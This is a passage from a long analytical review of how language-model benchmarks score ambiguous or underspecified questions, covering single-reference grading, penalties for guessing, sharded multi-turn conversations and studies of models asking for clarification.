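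Changing *u* in the formula predicts accuracy in real use only if *a* and *b* stay the same there. This is doubtful, especially for *b*, because an underspecified search query often has a default reading, while the message about the friend who barely talks anymore has none.

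## How a single reference answer raises or lowers the score

Suppose a benchmark includes Tang and colleagues' question about who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book, and the only reference answer is Sterling Holloway, from the 1967 film. A model that always answers for that film gets full marks, although some users meant the 2016 one. A model that always answers Scarlett Johansson, who voiced the snake in 2016, gets no marks, although its answer would have satisfied those users.

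### A probability for each reading

Let *p*ᵢ be the share of users who mean reading *i*, and *m*ᵢ the probability that the model's reply gives the right answer for that reading. The share of users who get the answer they wanted is

*U* = Σ *p*ᵢ*m*ᵢ.

A benchmark whose reference answer belongs to reading *r* measures only

*S* = *m*ᵣ.

Suppose that 70% of the people asking about the snake mean the 1967 film. (This figure is invented.)

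| Reference answer | Model's reply | Benchmark score | Users who get the answer they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holloway | Holloway | 100% | 70% |
| Holloway | Johansson | 0% | 30% |
| Johansson | Johansson | 100% | 30% |
| Johansson | Holloway | 0% | 70% |

When a question is ambiguous, a single reference answer makes the score too high if the reply matches it and too low if the reply doesn't. The error is small if nearly all users mean the same thing. If a model always answers correctly for the interpretation the reference assumes, the benchmark overstates its accuracy by a factor of 1/*p*ᵣ, where *p*ᵣ is the share of users who mean that interpretation. This factor is 1.43 if the share is 70% and 1.05 if it is 95%.

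Over many questions, the errors can cancel. If *q*ᵢ is the probability that the benchmark's writers choose reading *i* for the reference, the average error is

*S* − *U* = Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)*m*ᵢ.

A benchmark with one reference answer per question is right on average if its references are spread across the readings in the same proportions as users' intentions, even though its grade on every ambiguous question is wrong for some users. It overstates accuracy if the references and the models' answers both follow the default reading more often than users intend it. It understates accuracy if the references often follow readings that most users don't intend and models don't adopt.

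### Grading the same replies twice

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues measured how much the choice of reference answer matters. Their benchmark, FinInteract, has 173 questions about company filings, 53 in English and 120 in Chinese. Each question has two readings with different answers. The default reading is meant to be the one a non-expert would assume from the question alone. A hidden note specifies the intended reading.

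GPT-5 wrote the questions, notes and answers from passages in the filings. A program rejected any draft that broke one of 14 rules, such as a draft whose note contained the answer or whose two answers were too close to tell apart. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini then each tried every question five times without the note. Wang and colleagues dropped a question if at least two of the ten attempts gave the answer for the intended reading.

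In the main comparison, the models received a passage containing both figures. GPT-4o gave the default answer to 37.0% of the questions and the intended answer to 12.1%. A benchmark that used the default answers as its references would therefore report 3.1 times the accuracy of one that used the intended answers. Wang and colleagues call this the "single-gold illusion".

The effect was much smaller for GPT-5, which scored 10.4% against the default answers and 6.4% against the intended ones. This difference, 18 questions versus 11, could easily be chance. GPT-5-mini scored zero on both because it asked which figure the user wanted, and nobody was there to reply. Without the passage, none of the three models scored above 2.3% on either reading, so the choice of reference answer made little difference.

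### What the factor of 3.1 depends on

For the question about Meta's operating income, Wang and colleagues label the apps segment's $62.87 billion as the default answer and the whole company's $46.75 billion as the intended one. (The company's figure is lower because its other segment lost about $16 billion.) These labels seem reversed, since most people who ask about a company's income presumably want the figure for the whole company. An ordinary benchmark would probably use $46.75 billion as its reference answer, and a model that answered $62.87 billion would deserve a lower score.

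Meta is probably not the only such case. Wang and colleagues showed five annotators the questions and passages without the notes and asked which answer they would record as correct. The annotators chose the default 66% of the time and the intended answer 34%. All five agreed on 93% of the questions, so disagreement among them can't account for most of the 34%. For roughly three questions in ten, all five must have chosen the reading labelled "intended". Wang and colleagues nevertheless take the result as confirmation that an ordinary benchmark would record the default.

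The factor of 3.1 also assumes that no user ever means the default reading, because FinInteract always assigns the user the other one. The questions come from filings instead of real users, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody knows what share of people would mean each reading. Taking the annotators' 66% and 34% as users' intentions, purely for illustration, GPT-4o would satisfy

0.66 × 37.0% + 0.34 × 12.1% ≈ 28.5%

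of users. A benchmark with only default references would then overstate its accuracy by a factor of 1.3. The next table applies the same calculation to other combinations.

| References follow | Users mean | Benchmark score | Users satisfied | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | Always the intended reading | 37.0% | 12.1% | 3.1 |
| Default 66%, intended 34% | Always the intended reading | 28.5% | 12.1% | 2.4 |
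| Always the default | Default 66%, intended 34% | 37.0% | 28.5% | 1.3 |
| Default 66%, intended 34% | Default 66%, intended 34% | 28.5% | 28.5% | 1.0 |
| Always the intended reading | Default 66%, intended 34% | 12.1% | 28.5% | 0.4 |

The last row uses FinInteract's own grading method, which would understate GPT-4o's accuracy by more than half if users resembled the annotators. These figures assume GPT-4o was equally likely to give the default answer whichever reading the annotators preferred. If its answers tended to match the reading they preferred, which seems likely, more than 28.5% of users would get the answer they wanted.

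The final filter also favors a large gap, because it keeps a question only if models rarely guess the intended answer. It probably made little difference by itself, since 98.5% of the questions that reached it passed. The instruction to write an intended reading that differs from the default matters more.

Wang and colleagues found a similar ratio outside finance, using 200 questions from AmbigQA. GPT-4o's replies matched at least one accepted answer 84.0% of the time, but matched the answer to a chosen target reading only 39.0% of the time, a ratio of 2.2. The ratios for two smaller models were 2.1 and 2.3. However, a benchmark with a single reference would not produce the 84.0% score, because it would not accept answers to every reading. The target was also the most specific reading, which few users may have in mind, although a random target still gave a ratio of 2.1. The comparison shows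 that GPT-4o often answers a different reading from the one the grader chose.

### When the reference makes a model look worse

A TriviaQA question asks who wrote the music known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes the Bride". These are two different pieces, the first by Felix Mendelssohn and the second by Richard Wagner, but the reference answer is Mendelssohn alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered Wagner and got no credit.

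Huang and colleagues tested how much underspecified questions lower scores. In all four datasets, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both did significantly worse on the questions the researchers' classifier had flagged as underspecified than on the rest. Unclear wording may not have caused the gap, since the flagged questions may also have been harder. Huang and colleagues therefore had the same two models rewrite the flagged questions to remove the ambiguity, keeping the reference answers unchanged. Each model then answered the questions the other had rewritten.

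The table gives the scores before and after rewriting, by word-overlap F1 and by a language model judge.

| Dataset | GPT-4o, F1 | GPT-4o, judge | Gemini, F1 | Gemini, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 → 57.3 | 58.0 → 73.4 | 38.8 → 50.0 | 54.9 → 68.1 |
| HotpotQA | 34.6 → 51.8 | 42.2 → 61.3 | 41.2 → 50.6 | 45.3 → 60.5 |
| TriviaQA | 75.8 → 83.6 | 84.3 → 92.8 | 76.0 → 74.4 | 84.3 → 87.6 |
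| FRAMES | 24.4 → 41.6 | 27.2 → 51.5 | 37.1 → 46.5 | 42.0 → 54.6 |

Only Gemini's F1 on TriviaQA fell, and the judge's score rose there too, so the fall probably reflects the wording of its answers.

The gains are large, but the rewriting model saw the reference answer and had instructions to make sure that this answer would fit the new question "without dispute". Some rewrites only clarify which meaning is intended. One question was which month came second in the Roman calendar, and the rewrite specified the early calendar, in which March came first. GPT-4o then changed its answer from February to April, the reference answer.

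Other rewrites answer part of the question. A FRAMES question asks who was King of Siam during the sixth deadliest single-day terrorist attack in American history. The rewrite names the attack and gives its date, 18 May 1927, which leaves only a simple question about Thai history. A HotpotQA question asks for the informal name of a group of universities. The reference answer is "colonial colleges", and the rewrite hints at it by mentioning "their founding during the colonial period".

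Some rewrites change what the question is about. When asked "Who is the richest club in the championship?", GPT-4o answered Leicester City, which has recently played in the Championship, England's second division. The reference answer was Manchester City, which plays in the Premier League. When the question was rewritten to ask which Premier League club had the highest revenue, GPT-4o answered Manchester City. The new question fits the reference, but it may not be what the person searching wanted to know.

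Huang and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound. They checked whether the rewrites gave away words from the answers, and found that the overlap usually increased but stayed at about 0.1 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1. This check can't detect the help in the King of Siam question, because the name of the attack shares no words with the name of the king. GPT-4o's judged score rose most on FRAMES and HotpotQA, whose questions often need several steps, so rewrites that solve a step may account for much of the improvement. It would have been useful to rewrite questions that were already complete in the same way, with the reference answer visible, because any gain on those could not have come from removing ambiguity.

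The experiment still shows that some failures occurred because the model interpreted the question differently from the way the reference answer did. It doesn't show how often the reference answer matched what users wanted, so it can't establish how much the original scores understated the model's accuracy for those users.

### Why guessing scores better than asking

A grader that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else encourages guessing even more than SimpleQA's combined score does. A clarifying question gets 0, so a guess can't score lower, and it scores higher on average if it has any chance of being right.

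Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that declining to answer never maximizes a model's expected score under such a grader, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way and gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, could give partial credit. They argue that developers who optimize models for these tests encourage confident guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeat the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*.

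In FinInteract, GPT-5-mini asked for clarification and scored zero. GPT-4o scored 12.1%, although it gave the simulated user an unwanted answer three times as often as the wanted one. It would have scored 37.0% on a benchmark that used default answers as references. A developer choosing between the two models on these scores would pick GPT-4o, which guessed instead of asking.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose penalties for wrong answers, stated in the instructions. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, its expected score from answering is

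*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *c* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2, which doesn't fit its own formula.) Choosing at random between two readings would then lose 1 point on average, so asking would be better even if it earned nothing.

However, *c* is the chance of matching the reference, which can be much higher than the chance of satisfying the user. Suppose that 70% of users mean the default reading but benchmark writers use it 95% of the time. Even at the 75% threshold, a model that has learned this can expect 0.80 points for answering the default reading, so it should answer, although 30% of users would get an answer they didn't want.

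Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover errors that depend on what the user meant but didn't say. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Nobody can detect the error from the question and reply alone.

### Accepting several answers

A benchmark can avoid penalizing reasonable readings by listing several reference answers. The simplest rule is to give full credit for any of them. Gemini would then have received credit for answering Wagner, but this rule overstates accuracy even more, because a model gets full credit whichever reading it chooses. In the Jungle Book example, a model that always answered Johansson would score 100% while satisfying 30% of users.

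A stricter rule rewards a model for giving all the accepted answers. *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses an F1 score that counts whole answers instead of words. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are accepted, and recall is the share of the accepted answers that the model gives. For the snake question, either name alone scores 0.67, both score 1, and both plus a wrong one score 0.80.

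They mainly wanted to train models that search for answers. They argue that training against one reference teaches a model to avoid other valid answers, and that scoring against one understates what models can do. To find missing answers, they had five search models try each question 16 times, then had four other models check whether the evidence supported any answer that differed from the reference. This added alternatives for 19.0% of the 49,938 training questions. The method is much cheaper than asking people to search Wikipedia, but it finds only alternatives that one of the search models produced. It also discards a model's alternatives if that model never finds the reference, so a question whose reference is wrong may not get a better one.

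Users do not always want an answer for every reading of a question. *Knowing but Not Showing* used a sample of AmbigQA in which 575 ambiguous questions had 2,460 rewritten versions, or about 4.3 each. If a question has four different answers and the model gives one of them, its F1 is 0.40, even if 95% of users wanted that answer. A model that asks a clarifying question still scores zero.

A benchmark could also weight each accepted answer by the share of users who mean it. A reply of "Sterling Holloway" would earn 0.7 and "Scarlett Johansson" 0.3, which would make the expected score equal to *U*. These weights are hard to find. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes versions of the MAQA and AmbigQA datasets that give each valid answer a probability estimated from co-occurrence counts in three collections of text, without relying on any model's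 predictions. But the amount written about an answer is an imperfect guide to what people mean, since a new film can get a lot of coverage while most questions are still about the old one.

### Stating the context with the question

The grader doesn't need these weights if it knows what the particular user wants. Malaviya and colleagues supply this context as follow-up questions with answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might be that the user has hypertension. Evaluators chose between replies from two models in three settings: no context, context for the evaluator only, and context for both the evaluator and the models.

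Context raised agreement among language model judges by about 3 to 11 percentage points, and every increase was statistically significant. Agreement among people also rose with context, by about 3 to 9 points, but only one of the six increases was significant.

Context also changed which model people preferred. Without it, they preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40% (the rest were ties). When both the models and the evaluators had the context, people preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first result amounts to about 40 wins against 33, which is close to even, and people still preferred Gemini, by 51% to 41%, when only the evaluators had the context. The change therefore seems to come mainly from GPT-4o writing better replies once it had context about the user, rather than from evaluators correcting an earlier mistake.

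Giving context only to the evaluator can show which users a model's ordinary replies suit. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate GPT-4o's replies for different kinds of user. Gemini's ratings suggested that the replies suited people in Western countries, people with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults better than others. Human ratings correlated moderately with Gemini's for age (0.65) and culture (0.53), but only weakly for income (0.28), with 25 questions for each. If the pattern is real, default answers fail some groups more than others, and an average score hides this.

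Giving the context to the model as well measures its accuracy on complete questions, which is weak evidence of how it performs when a user leaves the context out. When GPT-4o received FinInteract's notes together with the passages, it answered 93.1% of the questions correctly, up from 12.1%. *Contextualized* questions are also far more detailed than ordinary ones, with an average of more than nine follow-up answers each in Malaviya and colleagues' data.

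A benchmark can measure accuracy for a user who leaves something out by giving the user's intended meaning to the grader but not to the model. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) does this with CondAmbigQA, a dataset of questions whose answers depend on an unstated condition. Each simulated user has one true condition, and a judge compares the model's answer with the reference for that condition.

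*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) extends the idea by giving credit for clarifying questions. It simulates one user for each accepted answer and checks whether a direct reply or a clarifying question leads to the answer that user expected. Ties go to the direct reply, so that the model doesn't learn to ask needlessly. For the snake question, if the model knew both answers, asking "Which film do you mean?" would satisfy both simulated users, while naming one actor would satisfy only one. The grader can detect this difference only if the conversation continues past the first reply.

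## Giving the same question over several turns

A conversation can supply a missing fact, but it also gives a model more chances to go wrong. To measure the net effect, a tester needs to ask the same question both in one complete message and spread over several. Benchmarks already contain the complete version. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) created the multi-turn version by sharding, which splits a complete question into pieces that a simulated user reveals one per turn. The paper was first released in 2025 and won an outstanding paper award at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

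### Splitting a question into pieces

One of their examples comes from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. How much profit does he make? The expected answer is $70,000, because the house is now worth $200,000 and Josh has spent $130,000. The sharded version has five pieces:

1. Josh has sold his home, and the user wants to know his profit.
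2. He paid $80,000.
3. The repairs cost $50,000.
4. The value went up by 150%.
5. The user knows nothing else and asks for the profit again.

A language model splits the problem into pieces and rewrites each as something a user might say. The first piece always states the goal, and the others should make sense in any order. The researchers then run three versions ten times each: the original problem, the pieces in one message, and the same pieces in shuffled order. They keep the problem only if both versions made from the pieces score at least 80% as well as the original. Finally, two of the researchers check and edit the pieces by hand.

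Even this supposedly complete problem arguably has two readings. If the 150% applies to the price plus the repairs, the profit is $195,000. Such flaws remain after sharding, so they affect every version of the problem.

In the conversations, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has all the pieces of the question, picks the one that best fits the tested model's last reply, and rephrases it. The tested model isn't told that more information is coming. It can ask a question, discuss the problem or attempt an answer. The conversation ends when an attempt is correct or the pieces run out, and the model gets the score of its best attempt.

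Three conditions use the same problem:

| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Full | The original problem in one message |
| Concatenated | All the pieces as a list in one message |
| Sharded | One piece per turn |

The gap between the full and concatenated results measures the effect of rewording alone, and the gap between concatenated and sharded measures the effect of spreading the pieces over turns. Spreading them out both lengthens the conversation and makes the model reply before it has all the information, and the second gap doesn't separate these two effects.

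In a translation test, the user supplied two more sentences of a German document on each turn, and the model translated everything so far. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini did worse than when it received the whole document at once. Splitting a task over several turns therefore seems harmless when the model can handle each piece separately. Problems arise when a later piece changes the whole answer, as the cost of the repairs does.

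### How much accuracy the models lost

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six tasks, running each problem ten times in each condition, and simulated more than 200,000 conversations in total. The table shows their published scores averaged over the models. All scores run from 0 to 100, but captions and summaries get partial credit on scales where even good models score low.

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
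|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Writing database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Calling software tools | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Solving maths problems | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Captioning tables | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summarizing documents | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Every model did worse on every task when the pieces came one at a time, with an average relative loss of 39%. The paper's introduction gives the drop as 90% to 65%, but that would be a relative loss of only 28%. The table's scores average about 66 for full problems and 39 for sharded ones, which is much closer to a 39% loss.

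Rewording explains little of the drop. Models scored about 95% as well on the concatenated problems as on the originals, although the researchers had already discarded problems that suffered badly from rewording. The drop was not noticeably smaller for stronger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B both lost between 35% and 38%, and the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

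Laban and colleagues split each of 31 complicated problems into two to eight pieces to test whether smaller pieces lower performance more. Splitting a problem in two was enough to cause a large drop. They conclude that the number of pieces matters little, but for GPT-4o the gap between good and bad runs grew from 19 points with one message to 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight.

### Good runs and bad runs

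The researchers use three measures to describe how scores vary between runs. If a model's scores on one problem are *S*₁, …, *S*₁₀, then

average performance *P* = (*S*₁ + … + *S*₁₀) / 10,

aptitude *A* = the 90th percentile of the scores,

unreliability *U* = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile.

Average aptitude across all the problems fell by 16% from the full to the sharded setting, and average unreliability rose by 112%. GPT-4.1's 90th-percentile score fell from 82 to 71, while its 10th-percentile score fell much further, from 68 to 24.

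Laban and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from unreliability rather than reduced ability. Their measures make this conclusion more likely on the four tasks where each run scores either 0 or 100. If a model solves a problem in two to eight of its ten runs, its aptitude and unreliability are both 100. A model that went from ten successes to three on every problem would therefore keep a perfect aptitude score, and all of its loss would count as unreliability. The finding does show that models can solve many sharded problems in at least some runs, but *P* is more useful to a user who has only one conversation.

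Making the model less random doesn't remove its unreliability in sharded conversations. Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability on full problems from about 18 points to 3, but in sharded conversations it stayed at about 30, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. Some randomness remains at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change every message after it.

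### How an early guess does damage

Suppose the simulated user mentions the 150% increase before the repairs. A model that answers immediately will probably give Josh's profit as $120,000. When the user mentions $50,000 of repairs, the model should subtract that cost, but it might instead keep its first answer and say that the repairs are already part of the increase.

One sign of this behavior is that, on maths and Python problems, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers measured position. A conversation ends as soon as an attempt succeeds, so if they measured position against the actual number of turns, every correct first attempt would fall in the last fifth.

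Answers also got longer as the conversation went on. Even correct Python programs were 27% longer in sharded conversations than in response to full problems, which suggests that models keep parts of earlier attempts instead of starting again. In the summarizing task, where the user supplied new documents on each turn, models cited the latest ones most. After eight turns, 20% of citations were to documents from the last turn and 8% were to documents from the second turn.

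*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) points out that comparing full and sharded scores can't show whether the model's earlier replies cause the loss. Removing those replies is a better test. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) did this with sharded GSM8K problems, leaving only the user's messages in the context, and scores partly recovered. In some of the conversations that recovered, the model had invented a detail when its replies were left in and carried it through to the final answer. In others, it had declared the problem impossible because of faulty reasoning in an earlier turn.

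A test by Laban and colleagues supports the same conclusion. After a sharded conversation had failed, the user said that the earlier answers were wrong and repeated every piece in one last message. GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6. When it received the same pieces in a new conversation, it scored 90.9. The last message contained everything the model needed in both cases, so the earlier conversation probably caused much of the remaining 14-point gap.

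Accurate conversation history can also help. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), a test of long answers to factual questions, found that models usually did worse at the end of a conversation than when they received the final question alone. But when the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with ones supported by evidence, the model did better than with the final question alone.

Training can also reduce the performance lost over several turns, so a large loss is not inevitable. Li et al. (2026), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, rewarded models for correct answers and for withholding an answer when they lacked information, which raised performance on sharded tasks from 62.6% to 75.1%. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models on sharded maths problems and closed between 75% and 100% of the gap between concatenated and sharded scores, though the smallest model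 became worse at single-turn problems.

### Newer models and factual questions

All 15 models in the original experiment are now old, but some newer ones have the same weakness. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated four of the tasks with GPT-5.2. Its average fell from 91 on full problems to 48.5 on sharded ones. (The paper gives 92.7 for the full problems, but the four scores it lists average 91.) DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning mode on, fell from 94.7 to 60.8. Liu and colleagues revealed the pieces in a logical order, so a confusing order can't explain these losses.

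Most of these tasks involve producing code or tool calls, so they may be a poor guide to factual question answering. Handa and Azad (September 2026) tested this directly in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*. They sharded 750 questions that require combining several facts, then ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models. One question asks who married a man who starred in the American television series *Marcus Welby, M.D.* In the sharded version, the user first asks who married someone, then says that the husband starred in something, and finally names the series. The reference answer is Barbra Streisand.

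The models answered either from memory or with passages that one of seven retrieval methods found in a collection of documents. In the main comparison, the search used all of the user's messages so far. The table gives word-overlap F1, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the ten models. The middle column is calculated from the losses that Handa and Azad report.

| Source of facts | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
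|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 23.0 | 20.5 | 19.0 |
| Average of seven retrieval methods | 43.6 | 37.8 | 38.5 |
| BM25, a keyword search | 36.5 | 24.8 | 30.0 |
| HippoRAG, a search over linked facts | 45.6 | 44.2 | 40.8 |

The relative loss from full to sharded was 17% when models answered from memory and 11.7% with retrieval, much smaller than the 39% in the original experiment. Unlike in that experiment, most of the loss came from rewording the question rather than from spreading the pieces over turns. From memory, rewording lowered scores by 2.5 points and spreading the pieces out lowered them by another 1.5. With retrieval, rewording lowered scores by 5.8 points on average, and spreading the pieces out raised them by 0.6. The average loss with retrieval therefore doesn't show that models handle information badly when it is given gradually.

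Splitting a question into pieces affects retrieval methods differently because some depend heavily on the query's wording. BM25 looks for matching words, so a list of conversational fragments is a poor query. It found 19% of the supporting passages from the concatenated pieces, versus 46% from the original question. Searching again on each turn raised the total to 35%. HippoRAG first extracts names from the query, which makes it less sensitive to phrasing, but it lost 3.4 points when the pieces came separately.

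Handa and Azad also compared pairs of full and sharded conversations in which the search had found every supporting passage. The sharded ones still scored 11.6 points lower, which they attribute to the models failing to combine evidence across turns. But they define the model's context as the earlier messages plus only the passages found on the current turn. If the supporting passages turned up on different turns, the model may never have had them all together. The 11.6-point gap also includes the effect of rewording.

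Unreliability did not always explain the loss. When models used retrieval, unreliability rose 47%, from 13.4 to 19.7 points, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points. When they answered from memory, unreliability hardly changed and aptitude fell by 4.0 points, so good and bad runs declined by similar amounts.

The drop in score also varied by model. With retrieval, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest score on full questions but lost 5.4 points when the questions were given over several turns, while Google's Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7. Luna's lead over Gemma was therefore 13 points in the single-turn test but about 8 in conversation.

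### When the user changes the request

Sharding assumes that the user wants the same thing throughout, but real users also change their minds. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (July 2026), Tack, Laban and Neville built conversations with three kinds of change. For example, a user looking for a restaurant in New York might add that they are vegan, change the location to Brooklyn, or switch from finding a restaurant to booking a table.

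The researchers built each conversation backwards from an existing benchmark question. By the last turn, the user always wants exactly what the original question asked for, so the original reference answer still applies. A language model invents the details that the user later replaces and the tasks that the user later abandons. Only the final answer is scored, so a lucky guess in an earlier turn gets no credit.

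The table shows GPT-5.5's accuracy when each kind of change happened twice.

| Changes during the conversation | Maths | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one complete message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Adding details | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Revising details | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Switching tasks | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

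Switching tasks did the most harm in maths and database queries. GPT-5.1 was also worse at recognizing what the user wanted after a switch. When asked to state the current request during maths conversations, it was right 98% of the time after two added details but only 82% after two switches.

Some differences are too small to interpret, since the maths column is based on 200 questions, the next two on 100 each and the last on 50. One example is the odd result that adding details hurt web research more than all three changes combined. A few software results also reflect the set-up more than how well the model understood the request. GPT-5.1 scored zero whenever the user switched tasks, and Tack and colleagues report that it often used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn.

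Adding details is the closest match to sharding, yet it lowered GPT-5.5's maths score by only 3 points, while GPT-5.2 lost 25 points on Liu and colleagues' sharded maths problems. The way the user delivers the information probably explains more of this gap than any improvement in the newer model, because GPT-5.1, which is older than both, lost only 1 point from added details. In Tack and colleagues' version, the first message already contains at least one detail, only two additions follow, and phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention" make it obvious that something is new, whereas a sharded problem can begin with no usable facts.

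### Does the model misjudge what the user means?

Liu and colleagues argue that models fail in these conversations because they misjudge what the user wants, even though they could do the task. They split the chance of a reply *R*, given the conversation *C*, into two parts:

P(*R* | *C*) = Σ P(*R* | *I*) × P(*I* | *C*),

where the sum covers every possible intention *I*. The first factor is how the model would respond if it knew the intention. The second is how likely it considers that intention, given the conversation. In their view, the first factor stays roughly the same over several turns and the second deteriorates. The model falls back on what an average user would mean, and it may treat a user's failure to object as approval of its last answer.

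As evidence, they added a second model, called a mediator, that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The main model receives only that request. The mediator follows general rules that another model derived by comparing failed conversations with the corresponding full problems. Adding the mediator raised GPT-5.2's average from 48.5 to 72.6, and GPT-4o-mini's from 53.6 to 73.9. GPT-4o-mini's average rose only to 56.5 with a tool that stores facts from the conversation and retrieves them later, so forgetting is probably not the main problem.

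The improvement is substantial, but it is also consistent with the older explanation. The main model receives only the rewritten request, without its own earlier wrong answers. One of the mediator's rules is to use only what the user said and ignore the AI's replies. Because the same step removes bad guesses and clarifies the user's intention, the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Two other experiments restated what the user wanted but kept the earlier conversation. In Laban and colleagues' test, repeating all the pieces at the end recovered about half of the gap between GPT-4o's sharded and concatenated scores, although the user's warning that earlier answers were wrong may have helped. Tack and colleagues restated the user's current request on every turn, which raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries after task switches from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it achieved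 with one complete message. Both explanations therefore seem partly right. The model appears to lose track of what the user wants, and earlier material in the conversation appears to interfere even after the user restates the request.

Liu and colleagues go further and argue that larger models can't solve the problem because the conversation lacks the necessary information. That is true early on, when nobody could work out Josh's profit, but by the end of a sharded conversation the user has supplied every piece. The mediator succeeds using only that conversation and some general advice. Laban and colleagues' models lost 39% of their performance on average, with losses ranging from 34% to 50%. Liu and colleagues cite a constant loss of about 60% across these models as evidence that size doesn't matter, but 60% is roughly the share of performance that the models kept.

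### Why accuracy can rise and fall with more turns

In Naik and colleagues' experiment on six datasets, the share of correct answers rose as later turns added information, from 11% to 83% on ShARC. In Laban and colleagues' work, the share falls when a complete question is split across turns (sharding). The results are compatible because the two studies use different baselines. Naik and colleagues compare later answers with the first reply to a question that often lacks a necessary fact, while Laban and colleagues compare them with the reply to a complete question.

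The problem about Josh's house shows both effects. After the first message, which contains no numbers, the model has almost no chance of giving the right profit. Its chances improve as the user supplies the price, the repairs and the increase in value, but they may still end up lower than if the user had supplied everything at once. Across the 15 models, the average score on sharded maths problems was 60, compared with 87 on full problems. Anyone answering from the first message alone would score well below 60.

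In one of Handa and Azad's conversations, the user wants to know when a series started and says on the second turn that it is *The Real Housewives*. The model finds the dates for the New York and Atlanta versions and answers with New York's, 4 March 2008. Two turns later, the user says the state is the one where the radio station WEKL broadcasts. The model works out that this is Georgia and correctly changes its answer to Atlanta's date, 7 October 2008. A test that scored only the first answer would mark the model wrong, even though its last answer was right.

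The usual order, from most to least accurate, should therefore be

complete question at once > complete question over several turns > first reply to an incomplete question.

Single-turn scores on complete questions tend to overstate accuracy for people who give their information gradually, while scores on incomplete questions tend to understate the accuracy those people could get by continuing the conversation. The 83% on ShARC may overstate accuracy for users who reveal one fact at a time, because the model may have received all the added details at once.

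This order does not always hold. A model can guess the user's circumstances correctly in its first reply, then change that guess when more details arrive. Repeated searching can also help more than the conversation hurts, as it did for BM25 compared with the concatenated pieces. Results also depend on the scoring rule. Laban and colleagues, like Handa and Azad, count the best attempt in a sharded conversation. A model asked which of two films has the older director could name one film, get another clue, name the other and receive full credit. The user would have two answers and no way to tell which was right.

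## Letting the model ask for what is missing

In a sharded conversation, the user eventually supplies every fact, whether or not the model asks. In other tests, the model receives an underspecified question and must ask a simulated user for the missing information. On each turn, the model can ask the user something or give a final answer, and in some tests it can also search for documents. The user reveals only what the model asks about, and a grader compares the final answer with what that user wanted.

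To succeed, a model has to notice the gap, decide to ask about it, ask for the right thing and use the reply. With the Housing Benefit question, it could overlook that the answer depends on age, notice this but answer anyway, ask for the user's town instead of their age, or learn that the user is 40 and rents an ordinary private flat and still say yes. A model that manages each step 80% of the time, given that it managed the steps before, will complete all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The final score doesn't show which step went wrong, so the most useful tests measure the steps separately.

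### Noticing a gap but not asking

*Knowing but Not Showing* compares the first two steps on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Ten models judged whether each question was ambiguous and, under a separate prompt, answered it. GPT-4.1 correctly labelled 75.5% of the ambiguous questions. When answering, it asked for clarification on 0.3% of them, or about two questions, and no model asked on more than 4.9%.

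The 75.5% overstates how well GPT-4.1 detected ambiguity, because the model also labelled 52% of the clear questions ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so for 4.9% of the ambiguous questions and 5.4% of the clear ones, so ambiguity seems to have had little effect on whether it asked.

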